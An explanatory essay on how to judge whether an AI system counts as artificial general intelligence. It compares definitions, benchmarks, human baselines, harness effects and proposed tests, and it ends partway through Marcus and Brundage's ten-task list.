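# Judging whether an AI system gives expert-level help across many fields and counts as artificial general intelligence

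## What general intelligence and helpful insight mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means a hypothetical AI system that performs at or above human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, according to *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Some other definitions are based on profits or economic growth rather than ability.

People usually contrast artificial general intelligence (AGI) with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. A chess engine, for example, can beat every human player but cannot write an email. An AGI would be a single system that could play decent chess, write the email, check a tax return and learn the rules of a game it had never seen before. People disagree about whether any such system exists yet, partly because they mean different things by "general".

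### Generality and performance level

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and performance level is how well it does each one compared with people. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist Musser treats the two as independent dimensions and gives a pocket calculator as the clearest case of high performance without generality, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), by contrast, were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything a user typed.

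Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges AGI almost entirely by generality. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines started to have language, and he made much the same argument in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Unlike a chess program, a program that predicts the next word of any text has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and users can then ask it for an open-ended set of things. On this view, the early language models were already general but not very good.

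Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, does not accept that today's models are generally intelligent. Bach argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet or use large amounts of computing power to answer the simplest query. It would read far less than a person does and learn better. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every test score and still disagree about AGI, because Agüera y Arcas counts the tasks a system can do, while Bach looks at how much data and computing power it needs.

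### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud needed a name for machines that could run a war economy without people. The paper defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", would acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in almost any part of industrial or military work, such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do the work in place of people.

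The name spread by a different route. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalled editing a book on powerful AI with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

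The editors avoided "strong AI", the phrase the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same thing, partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for a program like Deep Blue, which played chess well. The philosopher John Searle had also tied "strong AI" to a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The editors could use "AGI" without taking a position on that question. The term also echoed the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

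Goertzel acknowledged that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. "General" can therefore only mean general enough, and someone has to decide how much is enough.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To book a flight, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model, carries out the tool calls it returns and determines when the work is finished.

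An agent consists of a model and a harness, which work together in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as a search for flights from Leeds to Oslo on Friday. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The next reply may be another tool call, such as one to reserve a seat. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

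Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing both parts at once, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome. For example, an agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

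The harness a model runs in can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, in two harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other kept the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other, where its best run at any setting reached 99.9%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after the company's engineers switched on the same two features.

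Which score belongs to Astra depends on what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They admit this is odd, a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A quiz on historical events, for example, no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the web. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues would give the people in the comparison the same tools. ARC Prize now reports results for both harnesses side by side, which seems the safest practice. A claim that "the model" reached some score is incomplete unless it names the harness.

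### Benchmarks, baselines and jagged profiles

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare systems. To judge from a benchmark score whether a system is at human level, testers also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

Whether a system matches humans depends on which humans it is compared with. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, play its games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. That excludes people who gave up, so the baseline may well reflect better-than-average players. ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve every game. But on the benchmark's own scale, which compares a player's efficiency with the baseline, OpenAI estimates that the average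 human tester scored 48% on the public set. (OpenAI has an interest in the human figure being low, though it worked from the official gameplay logs.) A system scoring 60% would be above the average tester but well below what people can do collectively. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For medical advice, a judge might compare the system with doctors instead, and would get a different answer.

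Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates the model's score, much as a leaked exam paper inflates a student's. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, so any public benchmark may end up in the training data, and Burnell and colleagues note that many good benchmarks are fully public. They propose keeping the test questions private and having an independent party check both the questions and the results.

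Even with a clean test and a fair baseline, an average can mislead when a system has a jagged profile, meaning that it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international report on the abilities and risks of AI, notes that in 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions while still failing at some seemingly simple tasks. People have uneven abilities too. The difference, according to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), is that competent adults notice their weak spots and work around them. A model that keeps proposing impossible chess positions may be able to write a few lines of code to check them, yet not do it. Observers who assume that skill carries over between tasks as it does in a person will guess wrong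 about where a system fails.

The economist Gans argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because the user cannot tell in advance which answers will be bad. The model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Gans cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

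*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) gives a small example of the gap between average and worst-case performance. It trained neural networks on a prediction task whose correct answers could be computed exactly. On ordinary inputs, the networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the paper's threshold for success. On inputs built to expose weak spots, the predicted probabilities were off by as much as a quarter. These were toy networks, not language models, so the result illustrates how such a gap can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

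Burnell and colleagues would replace the single average with a profile. They divide mental ability into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and for each one they would measure the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. If a system beat 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, the profile would show both figures.

### Competence, insight and helpfulness

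Everything so far concerns competence, meaning whether a system can do a task to a stated standard. People who ask whether an AI gives expert-level help usually also want to know whether it produces insight and whether it is helpful. An insight is an idea that is new to the people concerned, correct, and important enough to change what they believe or do. An AI is helpful if people do better with it than without it, a difference researchers call uplift.

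Suppose a freelance illustrator gets a contract from a new client. Her lawyer objects to one clause, which gives the client all rights to her rough sketches. She pastes the contract into a chatbot for a second opinion, and it explains every clause correctly and objects to the same one. That is competent work, about what a junior lawyer might produce, but it contains no insight, because she already knew about the clause. If she spends an hour reading the answer and then makes only the changes she had already planned, she has lost that hour and the answer has not helped her.

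Now suppose the chatbot also says that the client pays thirty days after "acceptance" of the work, but that another clause lets the client cancel at any time before acceptance and pay nothing. She could finish the whole job and have no right to payment. If that reading is right and her lawyer missed it, the answer contains an insight. The definition has to mention the people concerned because a lawyer who had already noticed the problem would learn nothing from being told about it. The insight still might not help her if it is item 23 in a list of 30 mostly trivial warnings and she stops reading at item 10.

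A chatbot can also help without offering insight. If it drafts her email to the client in a minute, and she would have written much the same email in half an hour, she has saved 29 minutes but gained no new ideas. Goertzel similarly told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did nothing Goertzel could not have done alone, but did it faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is one user's impression of one model, but it is coherent, and it isn't grudging, because getting more done is a real benefit.

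Each of these properties needs its own evidence. Burnell and colleagues do not think tests of mental ability can replace trying a system in the work it is meant to do. The international report describes a related problem, which it calls an evaluation gap. As Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* puts it, benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Insight is even harder to test. Burnell and colleagues cite the common view that a creative product must be both novel and of high quality, but note that quality is subjective and varies by field, especially when the product has entirely new features.

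### The order of the judgement

A sound judgement starts with a definition of AGI, followed by a pass mark, tests and a verdict. Public claims often include only the verdict. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that neither Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named a definition, test or threshold when they spoke in September 2026 as though AGI had arrived. It also notes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

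Without an agreed test, it matters whether the criteria are set before or after the results are known. Someone who already has Astra's results can choose between 62.7% and 99.9%, and between the average tester and the successful one, to get the answer they want. Someone who had written down the harness, the comparison group and the passing score in August, before the model came out, would have had to accept whatever result those criteria gave.

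## Choosing a definition of AGI

Most definitions of AGI fall into four families. Economic definitions are based on the paid work a system can do, cognitive ones on how its mental abilities compare with a person's, and learning-based ones on how efficiently it learns new skills. Graded definitions use a series of levels instead of a single threshold. The choice matters because a system can easily qualify as AGI under one family but not another.

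### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", so systems that only match people don't qualify. METR's working definition sets a higher standard of quality but covers only non-physical work. It requires AI that can take over nearly all such work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months. METR also lists two purely economic definitions. One is $100 billion in profits, which press reports attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI. The other is 10% growth in the world economy, which came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

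An economic definition is attractive because many people care about jobs when they ask whether AGI has arrived. Wages also provide a rough scale, and nobody has to settle how the system works inside. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) accept these advantages in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that examines nine earlier definitions, but they point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also object that a system has to be in use before it produces any economic value. An AI that could draft wills perfectly well would earn nothing in a country where only lawyers may draft them, though its ability would be the same there as anywhere else.

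Conversely, Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a system can displace workers because it is cheap, without matching their thinking. Automatic telephone exchanges, which no one would call intelligent, replaced human operators.

OpenAI's use of the term has become unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. When GPT-6 Astra launched, *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted the charter's definition and reported that the company thought the model likely marked the onset of AGI. On the same day, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, but that its president, Greg Brockman, personally thought "we're there". To check Brockman's opinion against the charter, a judge would need to know which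 work Astra does better than people, and which people it outperforms.

### Cognitive definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models. They use ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, hearing and speed, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. A system needs the abilities one educated person often has, not the combined knowledge of every profession. Physical skills and specialised job knowledge do not count. They call this human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level AI".

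The list is fixed in advance, so a developer can't easily test only what its system does well. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Its overall score in the paper was 57%.

A system can also fall short for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. The tests include keeping a musical beat and reacting quickly to a signal. A deaf mathematician would lose much of the tenth of the score that depends on hearing, yet few people would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Aguilera Briones raises the deeper problem that a test psychologists have validated on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Repeating a list of words after an hour is evidence of a person's memory, but it shows very little when a system still has the list in its input.

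### Learning-based definitions

ARC Prize, whose puzzle games were used to test Astra, would count a system as AGI if it could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. The idea comes from François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark and also developed a formal measure that accounts for a learner's prior knowledge. Under the roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, a system must be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can, but not necessarily as efficiently.

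A developer can often raise a system's score on a familiar kind of task by training it on more examples. Chollet's definition does not count such gains, because it requires the system to manage with little preparation. The definition therefore suits anyone who needs a system to cope with situations its developers did not foresee. It also fits Bach's criticism of systems that have to train on the whole internet.

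No one can test "any skill", so puzzles have to stand in for other skills. Critics say ARC measures aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Aguilera Briones reports that its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. This reply is good while systems fail but much less useful once they succeed, because a system that learns small games quickly may still be slow to learn how to negotiate a lease. Astra has scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, so this is now the more important weakness.

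### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues think a single threshold leaves out too much, so they rate performance on a scale, separately for narrow and general systems.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
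| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

In "Levels of AGI", a general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most mental tasks, though it may do better on some. It must also be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help. The paper rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging because they were Competent at only a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code.

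The 50th percentile is measured among people who have the skill in question. To be Competent at translating Finnish, a system has to do as well as the median person who can translate Finnish, and at tax law, as well as the median person who knows tax law. This is a high standard, which no human meets across most skilled tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AGI, uses "AGI" for roughly median human-level intelligence and equates this with Competent AGI. The two standards differ, because the median human cannot translate Finnish at all.

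The scale has the advantage that most other definitions can be placed on it. Morris and colleagues place Shanahan's definition at Competent, and the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging. They think the OpenAI charter's definition fits Exceptional better than any lower level, which would make Brockman's opinion of Astra a claim about 99th-percentile performance. That placement is debatable, because the charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform. If it means the typical worker in each job, a system not far above Competent would meet the definition.

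Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. They also suggest an easier way to rule a system out, by finding tasks that people can typically do but it cannot.

### Degrees of generality

The Levels grade performance finely but sort systems into only two groups by range, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects needs to know the degree. Above a zero point for systems that can do nothing in any domain, they propose five levels:

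1. **Single speciality:** the system masters one task and cannot transfer the skill even to close relatives. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is here.
2. **Task domain mastery:** it masters a group of closely related tasks. Their example is Waymo's self-driving car.
3. **Multiple task domain mastery:** it works across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
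4. **Majority task domain mastery:** it works across most domains of human mental work.
5. **Fully general:** it can do every human mental task in every domain.

Their objection seems right. A self-driving car has a wider range than a Go program and a much narrower one than a chatbot, and a two-way split has to group the car with one of them. But the five levels cannot replace the percentiles. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at the same level even though Claude could use tools and reason through harder requests, and the scale does not define how well a system must do to "operate successfully" in a domain. A useful claim needs both measures. An example is the claim that a system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in most domains of mental work.

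### The case that AGI has already arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that the leading language models of the time were the first true examples of AGI. They reason that earlier AI was narrow because it did only the tasks its engineers had trained it for, while a language model can take on a task nobody planned, given only a description or a few examples in the user's message. They describe these models as general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input and output they handle, the languages they use, and their ability to follow new instructions.

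Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models made arithmetic mistakes and invented citations. They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was still general because it could be programmed for all kinds of calculation. They also note that fixing every flaw, including the ones humans share, would require a superintelligence.

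Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, treated Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay as another in a long line of premature announcements. Morris and colleagues give the better reply. They agree that generality is crucial but also require a measure of performance, because a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct has not achieved enough. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want to classify a new kind of machine, and the ENIAC comparison works well for that. Someone deciding whether to trust a system's tax advice needs to know how good the advice is, which can't be judged from the range of tasks the system can attempt.

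This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Systems that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 can no longer fairly be called weak at arithmetic. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a more recent *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that generally intelligent systems exist "by reasonable standards". Anyone who still disagrees has to rely less on mathematics and more on weaknesses in areas such as lasting memory.

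### The case against the concept

Other critics think the question has no good answer because the concept of AGI is faulty. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is not general. Humans seem general to themselves, they say, because they don't notice what they cannot do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is far weaker than a good chess program. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is much less bad than other people.

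If that is right, a definition modelled on humans does not define general intelligence. A definition that covers every possible task also fails, because a system with finite resources would have to spread them over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost nothing for each. The paper rejects the best-known definitions as inconsistent, unachievable or impossible to assess. Its table lists OpenAI's definition twice, once attributed to Morris and colleagues, and gives a different objection each time. In place of AGI, the paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that they do and could also do tasks that humans cannot. Testers would measure how fast it adapts to new tasks.

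The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Different problems need different abilities, she argues, and these abilities can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer, more convincingly, that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

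A better, more modest reply is that "general" rarely means "total" in ordinary English. A general practitioner, for example, does not do brain surgery. Goertzel conceded long ago that the "general" in AGI does not mean "total" either. A definition that names its range, such as the mental tasks that educated adults can do, is coherent even if that range is a tiny part of all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about words, and reply that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field. If so, researchers should choose their goals carefully, but they can still test a system against a stated range. The replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose has a similar gap, because somebody has to decide which tasks are "important".

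### Choices inside any definition

A definition of AGI may compare the system with the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert, or the best human alive. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, uses three grades because the term covers so much. Weak AGI performs tasks at the average human level, partial AGI does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and full AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level on its own. An announcement that "AGI is here" could refer to any of these grades.

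**Most tasks or all.** Small changes of wording can make a large difference. Aguilera Briones cites surveys that asked experts when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the experts did not reach even odds until 2116, 69 years later. Those forecasts are older than today's systems and are no guide to when AGI will come. Requiring "all" tasks also lets one obscure failure disqualify a system, while "most" could mean 51% or 95%, so a judge who chooses "most" should give a percentage.

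**Mental work only, or physical work too.** In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That looks a little like lowering the standard, but a better reason for leaving out physical work is that a paralysed person can be as intelligent as anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. Morris and colleagues count physical skill as adding to generality but don't require it for AGI.

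Taken literally, the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter includes roofing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what a sentence written in 2018 meant. It makes sense to count only mental work when judging the quality of advice, but a prediction that AGI will replace most workers has to count physical work too.

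A definition of AGI should say whether it applies to one system or several. The charter refers to "systems", so a thousand specialised programs could satisfy it together even if none of them could do more than one job. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI with the abilities of a single adult. Many products fall between the two, because they pass each request to whichever model or tool suits it. A reasonable rule is to count a product as one system if it does this by itself, but not if the user has to know which program to open, because then the generality comes from the user. The definition should also say whether the AI is compared with individuals or groups, since a system may outperform any one lawyer but not a law firm. *From AGI to ASI* reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

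**Cost and speed.** Suppose a system writes legal opinions as good as a specialist's, but each one takes three weeks and costs $50,000. It could count as Expert under the Levels, which set no limit on price. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but price isn't counted. The charter mentions neither. The simplest remedy is to allow the system no more time and money than a human professional would need for the same task.

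### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones tests the definitions themselves against five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it makes clear if the system must act on its own, whether it specifies the standard or group for comparison, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. The paper rates each definition low, partial or high on each criterion and deliberately gives no total, because a total would hide the disagreements. It also adds a fifth family of definitions, which counts a system as AGI if it beats people at a set of tasks that the claimant may choose.

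| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Graded (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Cognitive (well-educated adult) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
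| Learning-based (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Chollet's definition is only partly stable because the second ARC benchmark was harder than the first, so scores on the two are not comparable. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, handles autonomy best because it grades autonomy separately and explains its role.

Aguilera Briones then tests the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The argument succeeds only under the loosest definition, which lets the claimant choose the tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" comes from the cognitive family of definitions, but the argument leaves out that family's requirement that a system match the adult across the whole range of abilities.

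A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. OpenAI, for example, wrote the charter and can revise it internally. A conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to certify the result, even though it does not make the definition wrong.

These ratings are the judgement of one person, Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the scores, and who acknowledges that independent raters have yet to try the method. The evidence about AI systems dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second ARC benchmark. Astra's results make that evidence out of date, but they don't affect the ratings of the definitions, which do not depend on how well any system performs.

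The Levels are probably the best starting point for judging expert-level help, despite their middling scores. They define "expert" numerically, and a judge can supply the missing list of tasks and the share of them a system must pass. The cognitive definition is better for judging whether a system has the same range of abilities as a person.

### A worked example

Imagine a system called Quill. Testers have established five facts about it:

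1. Working without supervision, it outperforms the people who now do the jobs that account for 60% of all wages.
2. On a broad list of mental tasks, which the testers fixed in advance, it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on 93%.
3. It cannot store new memories. Its harness saves notes in files, and Quill searches them at the start of each day.
4. It can learn unfamiliar skills, but it needs about 40 times as much practice as a person.
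5. It has no body and cannot control a robot.

Quill meets the economic definition because 60% of the work, measured by wages, is a majority. Its lack of a body rules out many of the remaining jobs but does not change the result. Quill also qualifies as Competent AGI under the Levels if the judge accepts 93% as a high enough share.

Quill fails the cognitive definition because it cannot store memories, and a system without that ability cannot reach 100%. The notes let Quill do its job, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, not a workaround. Quill also fails the learning-based definition because it needs 40 times as much practice as a person.

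Some of these verdicts could easily change. Quill would fail the economic definition if its jobs accounted for 45% of wages. It would probably fail the Levels too if the judge decided that a Competent system must match the median adult at learning new skills, as Morris and colleagues' emphasis on learning might suggest.

An accountancy firm that wants its books done could reasonably use Quill, whatever it is called. A hospital that wants a trainee who will improve over a year on the wards should choose someone else because of the third and fourth facts.

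## Setting the pass mark before the test

Someone who already knows that Quill, the imaginary system, scored 93% can set the pass mark at 90% or 95%, and either will sound reasonable. The best protection against this is to write down the pass mark before anyone has the result.

Choosing a test after seeing the results can greatly change the verdict. Suppose there are five respectable tests of general intelligence, and a borderline system has a 30% chance of passing each. If a judge picks one test in advance, the system has a 30% chance of being judged generally intelligent. If the results are independent, an enthusiast who waits for all five will find at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and a sceptic looking for a failure will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%. Real test results tend to be correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but choosing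 afterwards still helps both sides.

### What to write down

A usable criterion has five parts: the tasks, the pass mark, the judge, the date and a rule for disputes. An accountancy firm that wants to know whether Quill can keep its clients' books might write:

- **Tasks:** the monthly accounts of 40 clients, which an outside auditor picks at random from last year's files. Quill gets the same documents and software as the staff had.
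- **Pass mark:** on at least 36 of the 40, Quill makes no more errors than the firm's median bookkeeper.
- **Judge:** the auditor, who does not know which accounts Quill prepared.
- **Date:** 31 March, with the version of Quill on sale that day.
- **Disputes:** a second auditor, named now, decides whether a doubtful entry is an error. Nobody may change the tasks once the first auditor has picked the files.

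It is easy to leave out the last part, because a word like "error" seems clear until two auditors disagree about one.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, shows how much a prediction's wording affects how easily it can be graded. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year. The review graded this "mostly false" but noted that AI systems' uneven abilities made it hard to grade. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that Taelin's company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as Taelin. The review graded this simply "false". Few people would accept Taelin's definition of AGI, but it is much easier to check than Musk's standard of being smarter than any single human.

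A specific bet can also help a sceptic change their mind. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt mocked predictions about AI that he considered overblown, and the discussion led to a bet about its mathematical ability. By August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt had conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

### Three single tests

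Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing thought "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a question that an experiment could settle. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning.

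In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time and then say which one was human. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture, the interrogators chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. When GPT-4.5 didn't have that persona, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and the far more capable GPT-4o, which also had no persona, 21% of the time.

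A machine has therefore passed by Turing's own figures, but few people took this to mean that AGI had arrived. The ELIZA result suggests a better explanation for this than bad faith, which is that the game measures how human a system seems. A very capable system can still sound like a machine. A model that gave a perfect answer on tax law in any of 40 languages would lose at once, because no person could do that.

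In the coffee test, which Scientific American says people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must make coffee in a stranger's home. The usual wording does not set the number of homes, the time allowed or whether the machine may break a cup, so one successful video in a tidy kitchen might count as a pass. A stricter version could require success in 18 of 20 homes chosen by a sceptic, within 20 minutes each, but a robot might still fail because of its hands rather than its intelligence.

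In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid for, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. The test is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it gives a score that can rise gradually. Somebody still has to list the jobs and decide what "acceptably" means, but both can be done in advance. In practice the test would be expensive, because there are hundreds of occupations and a fair trial of just one could take months.

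### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a much more detailed attempt in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. They agreed that success at eight of ten chosen tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They expected ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts the next two, while the last four are at the limit of what the best humans can do.

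| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
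| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Best humans |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Best humans |
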